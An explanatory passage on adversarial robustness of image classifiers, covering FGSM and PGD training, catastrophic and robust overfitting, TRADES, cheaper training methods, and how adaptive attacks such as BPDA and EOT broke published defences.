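Training needs new attacked images at each step because each update changes the weights that PGD used to compute the old ones. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in running PGD from several random starts within a step, since each image gets a new random start the next time it comes up.

A K-step attack needs K gradient computations per batch, and the weight update needs one more. Ordinary training therefore takes one gradient computation per batch, FGSM training takes two, and training against seven-step PGD takes eight.

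### Which direction lowers the worst-case loss

The weight update treats the attacked picture as fixed, although the worst change to the picture depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem, an optimisation result from 1967, justifies this if the loss varies smoothly with the weights and a single change δ* gives the highest loss. The gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights then equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at x + δ*, with δ* held fixed.

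Deep networks don't meet these conditions. ReLUs have a corner where the slope jumps, so the loss is not smooth everywhere. Mądry and colleagues set this aside because training almost never lands exactly on a corner. PGD also finds only a local maximum, but they argued that the theorem still applies within the smaller region where that maximum is the highest point, so the update at least makes progress against the adversarial example that PGD found. But *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) argues that even the version of the theorem for non-smooth losses needs the change that truly maximizes the loss, and that a wrong one can give a gradient of zero, which leaves the weights unchanged.

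Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, showed that even a perfect attack isn't enough. They gave a counterexample to the claim, in the paper by Mądry and colleagues, that the gradient at a worst change always shows how to lower the worst-case loss. A small example with two weights, a and b, shows how the claim can fail when two changes tie for worst. Suppose the attacker has only two options, and the losses they cause are

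first change: 1 + 2a + b

second change: 1 − a + b

At a = b = 0 both losses are 1. Training against the first change with a step size of 0.1 moves a to −0.2 and b to −0.1. The first loss falls to 0.5, but the second rises to 1.1, which raises the worst-case loss. A smaller step doesn't help, because any step in this direction raises the second loss. Lowering b alone by 0.1 would have reduced both losses to 0.9.

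The published proof shows that moving the weights along the gradient raises the worst-case loss. Its conclusion, that moving them the opposite way lowers the loss, does not follow, because in the example both moves raise it. Near-ties are plausible in real networks too, since Mądry and colleagues found that many separate changes to a single picture can give almost equal loss.

Latorre and colleagues proposed a method that looks for a better descent direction, and on CIFAR-10 it raised robustness faster early in training. Plain PGD training still did better on networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation, and they acknowledged that current theory cannot explain why. Danskin's theorem therefore motivates adversarial training, but the evidence that such training works comes from experiments.

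### FGSM training

Szegedy and colleagues had trained on a mixture of clean and adversarial pictures, but their optimiser was too slow for extensive experiments. With FGSM, Goodfellow and colleagues could generate new adversarial examples at every training step. They minimised the average of the losses on each clean picture and its FGSM version.

Adversarial training reduced a maxout network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9% (MNIST, ε = 0.25). It also slightly improved accuracy on clean digits. A smaller maxout network's error rate fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger one averaged 0.782% over five runs. However, when the adversarially trained network misclassified an FGSM example, its average confidence in the wrong answer was still 81.4%.

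As a control, Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on random noise of the same size. These networks still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples when the noise moved every pixel by exactly ε up or down, and 90.4% when it moved each pixel by a random amount within ε. The benefit of FGSM training must therefore have come from the direction of the perturbation. However, the FGSM-trained network was tested with the same attack used in training, so the results could not show how it would fare against a stronger one.

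Mądry and colleagues later ran that test on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Their wide network, trained on FGSM examples, correctly classified 90.3% of clean pictures, 95.1% of FGSM examples and 0.0% of PGD examples. FGSM therefore seemed to make the pictures easier to classify. A large MNIST network trained on FGSM examples showed the same pattern at ε = 0.3, with accuracies of 92.9% on clean digits, 99.9% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD.

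Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had named this effect label leaking in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016). FGSM uses the correct label to compute the gradient, so the pattern it adds to the picture carries information about that label. Because a single step produces a narrow, predictable set of patterns, the network can learn to respond to the pattern instead of the picture. Such a network does better on FGSM examples than on clean pictures but has no defence against other changes.

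Weak attacks would not have revealed the failure. The wide network was still 95.0% accurate when FGSM started from a slightly randomised picture, and 67.6% accurate on PGD examples computed on a small, ordinarily trained network. PGD examples computed on a separately trained copy of the FGSM-trained network reduced its accuracy to 0.0%, so an attacker could have defeated it without access to its weights.

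With smaller budgets, the loss is often close to linear within the allowed region. FGSM then finds nearly the same changes as PGD and is a reasonable attack to train on.

### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM training lowers the loss at one altered version of each picture, the one FGSM reaches with its full step of ε. It doesn't force the loss to be low between the original picture and that version. The curve L(δ) = δ − 2δ² from the previous section, for example, peaks at a δ smaller than FGSM's full step. A network with such a loss appears well defended during training, but an attack with shorter steps finds the peak.

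*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls a training image abnormal if a single-step attack lowers its loss. A few such images appear before other signs of trouble, which suggests that the loss has already begun to curve. The network's robustness to multi-step attacks then collapses, often within one pass through the training data (an epoch). Researchers call this collapse catastrophic overfitting.

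In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) tracked the collapse by saving the weights of a standard 18-layer residual network every 100 batches as it trained on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at ε = 8/255. The network's accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. Most of the fall took place within 100 batches, during which accuracy under PGD dropped from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Monitoring only clean accuracy and accuracy under FGSM would not have revealed the problem.

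Pan also measured the cosine of the angle between the training attack's direction and PGD's (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). In the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse, the cosine fell from 0.79 to 0.32. By the end it was zero, and the FGSM examples had become almost harmless. Three-step PGD also failed to reveal the collapse, since accuracy under it rose to 86% while ten-step PGD defeated the network. The training had unintentionally produced gradient masking.

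To find out why training doesn't repair the damage, Pan measured training loss and robustness along a straight line from an average of recent weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. The training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while robustness fell by 69 to 77%, so the loss gave almost no signal for restoring robustness. This fits the explanation that the loss surface is bent, though Pan's propositions are informal and the detailed measurements come from one small architecture on one dataset.

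### Training against PGD

A curved loss is a weaker defence against PGD, which recomputes the gradient at each step. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks on inputs attacked with seven PGD steps of size 2/255, within a total perturbation budget of 8/255, and tested them against 20-step PGD. The table gives their results for the wide network.

| Training | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
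|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

PGD training lowered clean accuracy by nearly eight percentage points, and the network still misclassified more than half of the attacked images. Mądry and colleagues called its robustness significant but "still far from satisfactory". Six years later, in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) made a similar judgement about all methods in which the trainer minimises the same loss that the attacker maximises.

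MNIST was much easier. A network trained against 40-step PGD at ε = 0.3 reached 98.8% accuracy on clean images and 89.3% under a stronger version of the attack, with 100 steps and 20 restarts. Its accuracy under the 40-step attack with one start was 93.2%, so the weaker attack had overstated its robustness by about four points. The later attacks described in the previous section lowered accuracy by only about another point, which suggests that most of the robustness for perturbations within this limit is real.

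Network size also mattered. Robust classification is harder than ordinary classification because the boundary between two classes has to avoid the whole region of allowed changes around each picture, not just the picture itself. Mądry and colleagues started with a tiny MNIST network, with two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and kept doubling it. The smallest networks learned to classify clean digits with ordinary training, but under PGD training they gave every digit the same label.

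On CIFAR-10, making the layers ten times wider raised the PGD-trained network's clean accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3%, but raised its accuracy under PGD only from 43.7% to 45.8%. The extra width had a far larger effect on the training pictures, where the average loss under attack fell from 1.11 to 0.0218, which corresponds to a probability of about 98% for the correct class. Training had thus almost solved the min-max problem on those pictures, yet the wide network still misclassified most attacked test pictures. Mądry and colleagues presented the low loss as a benefit of size, but the gap between training and test results was also an early sign of a problem that other researchers studied later.

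### The MNIST network under a different norm

In the first version of their paper, Mądry and colleagues also claimed that the MNIST network had "significant resistance" to ℓ2 changes, even at a budget of 4.5, although they had trained it only against ℓ∞ changes. They withdrew the claim in the revised version and reported the gradient-free attack mentioned in the previous section, which showed that PGD's figure was misleading.

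A budget of 4.5 lets an attacker turn 20 pixels from blank to full ink, since the square root of 20 is about 4.47. High accuracy at that budget should have been a warning that PGD was failing. The network was still more robust to ℓ2 changes than an ordinarily trained one.

The threshold that Mądry and colleagues suspected is visible in the weights. The robust network used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer, and each of the three had a single nonzero weight. After the ReLU, such a filter outputs zero for any pixel below a certain value. MNIST pixels are mostly close to 0 or 1, so a threshold in between removes the effect of small changes to blank pixels. This protection is real under an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, because an attacker can't change a blank pixel to full ink. Under an ℓ2 limit, an attacker can change a few pixels that much, but the loss is flat below the threshold, so its gradient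 doesn't show PGD which ones to change.

Accuracy also dropped sharply once ε went slightly above the training budget of 0.3, whereas on CIFAR-10 it declined smoothly as ε grew. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) describes adversarial training as generally giving good measured robustness, at least to the kind of change used in training. Such experiments show resistance only to the attacks that the researchers ran, within the norm and ε used in training.

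### TRADES

PGD training in its usual form asks only for the right label on the attacked picture. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separated accuracy from stability. Their method, TRADES, minimises

L(θ, x, y) + β · [ the maximum over δ in Δ of D(output on x, output on x + δ) ]

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean picture. The second penalises the largest disagreement an attacker can cause between the network's outputs on the clean and altered pictures. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The attacker doesn't use the correct label but needs a random start, because both the disagreement and its gradient are zero at the clean picture.

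The constant β sets the balance between the two aims. Using a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), Zhang and colleagues reported about 88.6% clean accuracy and 49.1% accuracy under 20-step PGD for β = 1, and about 84.9% and 56.6% for β = 6. The 56.6% is nearly 11 points above the 45.8% reported by Mądry and colleagues, although the networks and training schedules differed. AutoAttack later reduced the 56.6% to about 53%, so part of the reported gain came from testing with a weaker attack. Zhang and colleagues derived the method from a theorem about the trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

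### Robust overfitting

Part of TRADES's advantage may also have come from when training stopped. *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) reports what happened when PGD training ran for much longer than usual. Robust accuracy on test pictures peaked shortly after the first reduction in the learning rate (the size of the weight updates) and then declined, even though the loss on attacked training pictures kept falling. In ordinary training, continuing for longer usually does little harm to test accuracy.

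The remedy was to attack held-out images during training and keep the weights that did best on them under attack. Rice and colleagues found that plain PGD training with this early stopping matched almost all the gains claimed for newer training methods, including TRADES. If a comparison stops one method at its peak and runs another to the end, the difference in their results therefore reflects the stopping rule as much as the training method.

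This problem is called robust overfitting. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) points out that it reduces robustness gradually, while catastrophic overfitting does so all at once. The paper links both to the loss of features that several classes share. In the catastrophic case, its measure of such features fell sharply along with robustness, but this doesn't show which decline caused the other.

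Averaging the network's weights also improves robustness. The trainer keeps a separate running average of the weights during training and uses it as the final network. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) compared PGD training with and without averaging on CIFAR-10. Averaging raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.33% to 50.49% and lowered clean accuracy from 85.35% to 82.36%. Their average mostly reflected the most recent 2,000 or so batches, about five epochs, and added only about 1% to the training time.

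### Cheaper training

The extra gradient computations add a lot of training time on large datasets. "Free" adversarial training, an early way to reduce them, computes the gradients for both the weights and the image in the same backward pass. It trains on each batch several times in a row so that the attack can build up.

In *Fast Is Better than Free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) returned to single-step attacks for training. They started FGSM from a random point in the allowed region, took a step slightly longer than ε and clipped the result. On CIFAR-10, six minutes of training gave 45% accuracy under PGD at ε = 8/255, a level free training took ten hours to reach. On ImageNet, the method reached 43% at ε = 2/255 in 12 hours, compared with 50 hours for free training. Part of the speedup came from low-precision arithmetic and a faster learning-rate schedule.

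A random start makes it harder for training to fit one predictable step. It can prevent catastrophic overfitting, a finding *SORA* (2026) credits to Wong and colleagues, but it doesn't do so reliably. Pan and Yao retrained more than 20 methods with the same architecture, schedule and data, using three random seeds for each. The table shows some of their results at ε = 8/255, with the standard deviation over seeds.

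| Training method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-10, training time | Tiny-ImageNet, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.17% | 37.28 ± 0.30% | 1,996 s | 14.87 ± 3.77% |
| FGSM with random start | 77.66% | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 1,902 s | 16.33 ± 0.67% |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 1,941 s | 18.79 ± 0.08% |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 50.10 ± 0.18% | 2,937 s | 10.20 ± 0.44% |
| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 2,605 s | 19.88 ± 0.09% |
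| PGD | 85.35% | 44.33 ± 0.08% | 6,954 s | 17.04 ± 0.08% |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 7,027 s | 19.77 ± 0.16% |

The 37.28% for plain FGSM training is compatible with the collapse to zero, because Pan and Yao kept the weights that did best against ten-step PGD on held-out images. A network that collapsed halfway through training is therefore scored on its weights from before the collapse. The large spread for FGSM with a random start shows that the outcome still depends on the seed.

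N-FGSM draws its starting noise from a wider range than ε. NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images, and LIET tries to remove the label information that leaks into the attack. On CIFAR-10, NuAT and LIET come within half a point of PGD with weight averaging in well under half the time. The single-step methods also use weight averaging, so the fair comparison is with the last row, which removes most of the apparent six-point lead over plain PGD.

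GradAlign, a method not in the table, targets the bending directly by penalising gradients that point in different directions at nearby inputs. It reached 47.99% on CIFAR-10 but took 5,612 seconds, which removes most of the time saving. NuAT's result on Tiny-ImageNet suggests that CIFAR-10 results alone are not enough to choose a method. Pan and Yao also helped to develop LIET, so an outside replication of the ranking would be useful. However, averaged PGD, which is not their method, still comes first on CIFAR-10.

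Other recent methods reach about the same accuracy. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) adapts the norm of the single step to the gradient, which takes 1.02 times the computation of FGSM training. With a noisy start and a term that keeps the outputs consistent, it reached 49.62% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 in the same benchmark. Pan's 2026 method combines two output penalties with a safeguard that resets the weights to their running average if accuracy under PGD on held-out images drops more than eight points below its best. It reached 50.45% on CIFAR-10, level with averaged PGD, and 27.15% on the harder CIFAR-100 dataset, where averaged PGD reached 26.90%. A run took about 1.05 hours, compared with about two for PGD training.

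For a small network without extra data, the most dependable method is still PGD training with averaged weights and a held-out attack to decide when to stop. The best single-step methods give nearly the same robustness for roughly half the computation or less, but have a higher risk of collapse. The highest published scores also rely on much larger networks and extra training data.

Pan's safeguard reduces that risk by an uncertain amount. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without it and none of four collapsed with it, but he notes that four successes are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%. It also fails for plain FGSM training, where the average drifts along with the weights. In one run, the network still scored well against ten-step PGD on the held-out images after it had lost its robustness on the test set, so no check made during training would have caught the failure.

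## Re-testing published defences with adaptive attacks

The people who propose a defence usually test it themselves, and they have little incentive to look hard for an attack that breaks it. In an independent re-test, someone else designs an attack for that defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* calls an attack adaptive if the attacker designs it after the defence is fully specified, uses knowledge of the defence, and is restricted only by the threat model. If the attack succeeds, it refutes the defenders' claim of robustness, whatever the re-tester's motives.

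### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed one of the first defences to attract wide confidence. It changes the softmax, the last step of a classifier, which turns the scores z₁ to zₙ into probabilities. The defender divides every score by a constant T, called the temperature:

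probability of class i = exp(zᵢ/T) / [exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(zₙ/T)]

A high temperature makes the probabilities more equal. The defender trains one network at a high temperature and records the probabilities it gives to the training images. The defender then trains a second network with the same architecture, at the same temperature, to reproduce those probabilities. The second network classifies new images at a temperature of 1.

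Papernot and colleagues reported that distillation cut an attack's success rate on one network from 95% to less than 0.5%. They said this was because distillation reduced the attacker's gradients by a factor of 10³⁰. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) added in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also worked against FGSM.

The first re-test came within a year. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, traced the tiny gradients to the temperature, T. Training divides the scores by T, so the network learns to produce scores about T times larger. The scores stay large at test time, when they are no longer divided by T. With T = 100, the absolute values of a picture's scores added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network.

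If an ordinary network scores the correct class 5 points above its only serious rival, the rival's probability is about 0.7%, and the cross-entropy gradient, which is proportional to that probability, is large enough to use. In a distilled network the lead might be 500 points, which makes the rival's probability about 10⁻²¹⁷. The 32-bit numbers that most networks use cannot represent anything below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computed gradient is zero. The image is no safer, because the same change to a pixel also moves the scores a hundred times further.

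An attacker who knows this can divide the scores by T again before computing the gradient. Carlini and Wagner made this change and two smaller ones to the attack that Papernot's group had used, which switches individual pixels fully on or off. Its success rate at making distilled MNIST networks output a wrong label chosen in advance rose from 0.45% to 96.4%, with an average of 36 pixels altered. The modified attack succeeded only 86% of the time on an ordinary network. Carlini and Wagner pointed out that this comparison is slightly unfair because they had tuned the attack to distilled networks, but it provides no evidence that distillation helped.

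### The Carlini and Wagner attack

A month later, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, published a more general attack that avoids the softmax altogether. Like the optimiser of Szegedy and colleagues, it looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen label t, instead of fixing a budget. In its ℓ2 form it minimises

(length of δ)² + c · f(x + δ)

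where f(x′) = max(highest score of any other class − score of t, −κ)

The function f is positive until the network classifies the input as t. With κ = 0, f then stops falling, and the attack can concentrate on shrinking δ. With a larger κ, the attack continues until t leads by a margin of κ. The constant c sets the balance between reaching t and keeping δ small, and the attack chooses it by binary search. To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, the attack writes each one as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searches over w, which can take any value.

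Carlini and Wagner chose the objective function f after comparing seven candidates on an ordinary network. Two of the candidates measured the gap between the best other class and the target, one in probabilities and the other in scores. The attack reached the hardest target label for only 18% of MNIST digits when it used probabilities, but for all of them when it used scores.

The attack also succeeded on every image Carlini and Wagner tested with distilled networks, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 and under all three norms. They concluded that distillation has almost no value. It did help a little on CIFAR-10, where the average ℓ2 change needed to reach a random target rose from 0.33 to 0.60. But a change of that size is still hard to see, and the rise is much smaller than the earlier reported fall in attack success, from 95% to 0.5%, had suggested.

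FGSM still failed on distilled networks after the scores were divided by T, and Carlini and Wagner said they did not know why. This hardly matters for the security claim, since an attacker needs only one method that works. Carlini and Wagner also found that examples computed with a large κ on an ordinary network transferred to the distilled one, so an attacker could break the defence without using the distilled network's gradients.

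Other researchers tried to detect and reject adversarial examples rather than classify them correctly, but this did no better at first. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) notes that by 2017 Carlini and Wagner's attack had got past ten detection methods.

### Nine defences from one conference

By 2018 most people who proposed a defence tested it against PGD or the Carlini and Wagner attack, and some reported high robust accuracy. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined all nine papers that claimed white-box robustness without a proof and were accepted that year by the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. They tested each defence under the norm and budget in its original claim.

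Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking caused by the defence's design. Adaptive attacks broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partly. The table compares the defenders' figures with the re-tested ones. Where a defence also had a version with adversarial training, the row shows the version without it.

| Defence | Dataset and budget | Accuracy under the defenders' attacks | Accuracy in the re-test |
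|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | no figure (a detector) | 5% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet, normalised ℓ2 0.01 | over 60% | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | one-step attacks only | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
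| Defense-GAN | MNIST, normalised ℓ2 0.005 | over 95% (no limit on the change) | 55% |
| PGD training | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 45.8% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.015 | 16% | 15% |

The two defences that withstood re-testing are both forms of adversarial training. PGD training had slightly higher accuracy under attack in the re-test than the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had published, so their attack had been at least as strong as the re-testers'. The other defence, the cascade method, adds examples computed on one network to the training data of a second, but its developers had claimed very little for it.

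### Rounding and other shattered gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner sorted the failures into three kinds. A gradient is shattered if it doesn't exist or points in the wrong direction, usually because the defender has added a step that can't be differentiated. For example, a preprocessor might round every pixel to one of eight evenly spaced levels from 0 to 1 before passing the image to the classifier.

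A pixel with the value 0.34 rounds to 2/7, or about 0.286, and so does one with the value 0.341. A tiny change doesn't affect the rounded value, so the gradient is zero, as it is for any pixel that doesn't lie exactly halfway between two levels. PGD therefore computes a gradient of zero for the whole picture and stays where it started. Random restarts don't help, because the gradient is zero at the new starting points too.

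The answer in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the picture forward through the real defence, rounding included. On the way back, when computing the gradient, the attacker pretends that the preprocessor left its input unchanged. Writing g for the preprocessor and f for the classifier's loss, the approximation is

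gradient of f(g(x)) with respect to x ≈ gradient of f, taken at the point g(x)

This is reasonable because a preprocessor has to return something close to the original picture, or the classifier would fail on clean inputs.

Suppose the approximate gradient for the pixel at 0.34 is positive and ε is 8/255, or about 0.031. The attack raises the pixel to 0.371, which is past the halfway point of 0.357, so it now rounds to 3/7, or 0.429. A pixel at 0.42 rounds to 3/7 both before and after the same increase. The attack can move every pixel without first working out which ones will cross a boundary, because an ℓ∞ limit applies to each pixel separately.

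If pixel values are spread evenly, about 22% will cross a rounding threshold, and each of those will jump by 1/7, or 0.143. The average shift is therefore 0.031, the same as without rounding. Rounding disables the gradient, but it barely reduces the damage an attacker can do to a roughly linear classifier, where many small shifts add up.

The forward pass has to include the real preprocessor. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used the approximation on both the forward and backward passes, the attack was far weaker against one defence and useless against another. In the rounding example, an attacker who did this would be optimising changes that the real rounding may later remove. BPDA's gradients are slightly wrong at every step, so it often needs more steps than ordinary PGD.

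Thermometer encoding resembles the rounding example. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Its designers wanted to break the near-linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner replaced the encoding's jumps with ramps on the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 1% at half the claimed perturbation budget.

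The designers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack at ε = 0.031. The re-test reduced this to 30%, well below what PGD training achieves alone. The encoding had weakened the attack used in training, so the network never trained on strong adversarial examples. Adding a defence that masks gradients can therefore weaken a defence that works.

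### Random and very deep defences

Other defences randomise the network or its input, so the attacker gets a different gradient on every run. Stochastic activation pruning switches off randomly chosen units in each layer. Random resizing and padding scales an ImageNet picture to a random size and places it at a random position inside a larger frame.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages out the randomness in a defence. At each step the attacker runs the defence several times, computes a gradient for each run and follows the mean. Suppose the true gradient for one pixel is 1, and each run adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 3. A single run gives the right sign 63% of the time, and an average of ten runs does so 85% of the time. Ten runs per step were enough to reduce the pruning defence's accuracy to 0%.

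The designers of the resizing defence had dismissed an attack over many random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used EOT to make the network give the attacker's chosen label for every picture, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the picture ten times out of ten.

The third kind of obfuscation comes from defences that run a long computation before classifying. PixelDefend uses a model of natural pictures to move each input towards a more typical one. Defense-GAN uses a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers z into a picture. The defence searches by gradient descent for the z whose picture is closest to the input, and passes only that picture to the classifier. An attacker who differentiates through hundreds of search steps gets a gradient that is either close to zero or extremely large.

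Reparameterisation avoids the search by considering only images the generator can already produce. The attacker writes each image as G(z) and optimises z directly. A perfect search would return such an image unchanged, so the attacker can leave the search out and differentiate through the generator once. On MNIST, this found adversarial examples for every digit, with changes about 1.5 times as large as those needed to fool an undefended network.

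Those examples did not fool Defense-GAN in practice. Its search is imperfect, and it moved the pictures away from the points the attacker had chosen. BPDA then succeeded on 45% of digits, which is why the table shows 55% and why the re-testers counted this defence as only partly broken. They had shown that its principle was wrong, while its implementation still resisted them for accidental reasons. (They also used BPDA on PixelDefend, so the three remedies don't match the three kinds of obfuscation one to one.)

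### Five warning signs

Most of the broken defences had given some hint of trouble in the defenders' own results. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists five observations that suggest masked gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some pictures.
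- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

None of these signs can appear if the white-box attack is working properly. An attacker who can change the picture without limit could replace it with one of another class, so if an unlimited attack fails, the fault must lie in the search. The published results for thermometer encoding showed the second sign. Examples transferred from another network reduced accuracy to 67%, while the designers' white-box attack left it at 80%.

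Many later defenders treated Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's list of five signs of gradient obfuscation as a test and argued that a defence showing none of them must be robust. The three had warned that the list might not cover every case. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents parametric noise injection as a counterexample. This defence adds random noise to a network's weights or internal values and learns during training how much to add. Its designers had checked it for all five signs and found none.

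Popovic and colleagues adversarially trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes, with and without the noise, and attacked them with ten-step PGD. The table shows the version of the defence with noise in the weights. For the last column, they averaged 25 gradients at each step.

| Network and ℓ∞ budget | Clean accuracy | PGD | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise, 2/255 | 82.90% | 65.44% | (no randomness to average) |
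| Noise, 2/255 | 83.16% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| No noise, 4/255 | 78.12% | 50.94% | (no randomness to average) |
| Noise, 4/255 | 82.02% | 60.60% | 44.50% |

At the larger budget, the noise seemed to add nearly ten points of robust accuracy. Averaging removed the gain and left the noisy network six points worse than the plain one. The other versions of the defence showed the same reversal, as did a transformer, a different type of network, tested on all 1,000 classes. Part of the six-point drop may reflect a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, because the noisy network did four points better on clean pictures. The original claim was about robustness, though, and better clean accuracy doesn't support it.

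It is fairly clear why the listed signs can miss noisy gradients. PGD still makes some progress with them, so many steps still beat one and larger budgets still help. The signs show when an attack has broken down, but are much less likely to show when it is only ten or fifteen points weaker than it should be. Popovic and colleagues recommended adding EOT to the checks, but conceded that the checks could still miss some cases.

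### Defenders who tried adaptive attacks themselves

After 2018, researchers increasingly reported testing their own defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry re-tested thirteen of these defences, all published at major machine-learning conferences, and got past every one (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2020).

One defence, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest few values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A slight change to the input can alter which values survive, so the gradient changes abruptly. The re-testers estimated a smoother direction from the loss at many nearby points, and accuracy fell almost to zero. Another defence was a detector that added noise to a picture and measured how the scores changed. The re-testers altered the input until its scores matched those of a genuine picture from another class, which left little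 difference to detect. Neither attack needed a new idea. The defenders knew they should adapt their attacks but had not found the right adaptation.

The pattern continued with *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), in which Fort and Lakshminarayanan gave a network each image at several resolutions and combined predictions from its different layers. They reported high robustness without adversarial training. Later that year, a group that included Carlini and Tramèr re-tested the defence, found severe gradient masking, and removed most of the robustness with standard adaptive techniques.

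Re-tests take an expert's time, so researchers have begun to ask whether AI agents can do them. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of image defences for agents to break. One agent broke 75% of the defences written as clean exercises, but only 13% of those in researchers' original code. These results come from models from early 2025 or before, and agents have improved so much since then that the figures are a poor guide to what they can do now.

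### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Singelée and colleagues, June 2026) presents a defence that readers can check against the paper's own tables. The defence trains image classifiers by trial and error. The network picks a label, partly at random, and receives a reward if the label is right. On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network trained in the ordinary way was 5.00% accurate under 250 steps of PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 7.0. The network trained by rewards was 55.77% accurate under the same attack, and its clean accuracy was only about two points lower than the ordinary network's.

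Almost all of the difference disappears under AutoAttack. The paper gives a budget of 7.0 for these tests too but doesn't name the norm, so comparing the two networks within each row is safer than comparing one attack with another.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ2 budget 7.0 | 5.00% | 55.77% |
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 15.42% | 16.71% |
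| Auto-PGD, targeted | 13.58% | 13.73% |
| Square Attack | 11.6% | 11.96% |
| PGD examples transferred from the ordinary network | 5.81% | 8.29% |

Two of the warning signs are present. Transferred examples were far more damaging than a direct attack, and raising the ℓ2 budget from 0.5 to 7.0 lowered accuracy under PGD only from 71.17% to 55.77%. Zou and colleagues measured the cosine between successive gradients during an attack and found about 0.8 for the ordinary network and about −0.2 for the defended one, so the attack on the defended network kept reversing direction.

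Another of their tests shows that the 56% overstates the network's robustness. Under PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, the network trained by rewards was 4.18% accurate. On a CIFAR-10 picture, a change within that budget has an ℓ2 length of at most 3.48, so all the successful changes also fit within an ℓ2 budget of 7.0. The network's robust accuracy at 7.0 is therefore at most 4.18%, and the ℓ2 attack missed adversarial examples for about half of the test pictures.

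Zou and colleagues similarly conclude that training by rewards alone hides adversarial examples from gradient attacks without removing them. They make a stronger claim for combining it with adversarial training, which gave 36.27% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, compared with 24.87% for adversarial training alone. The advantage also held under Square Attack and transferred examples, which is better evidence of robustness than a PGD result.

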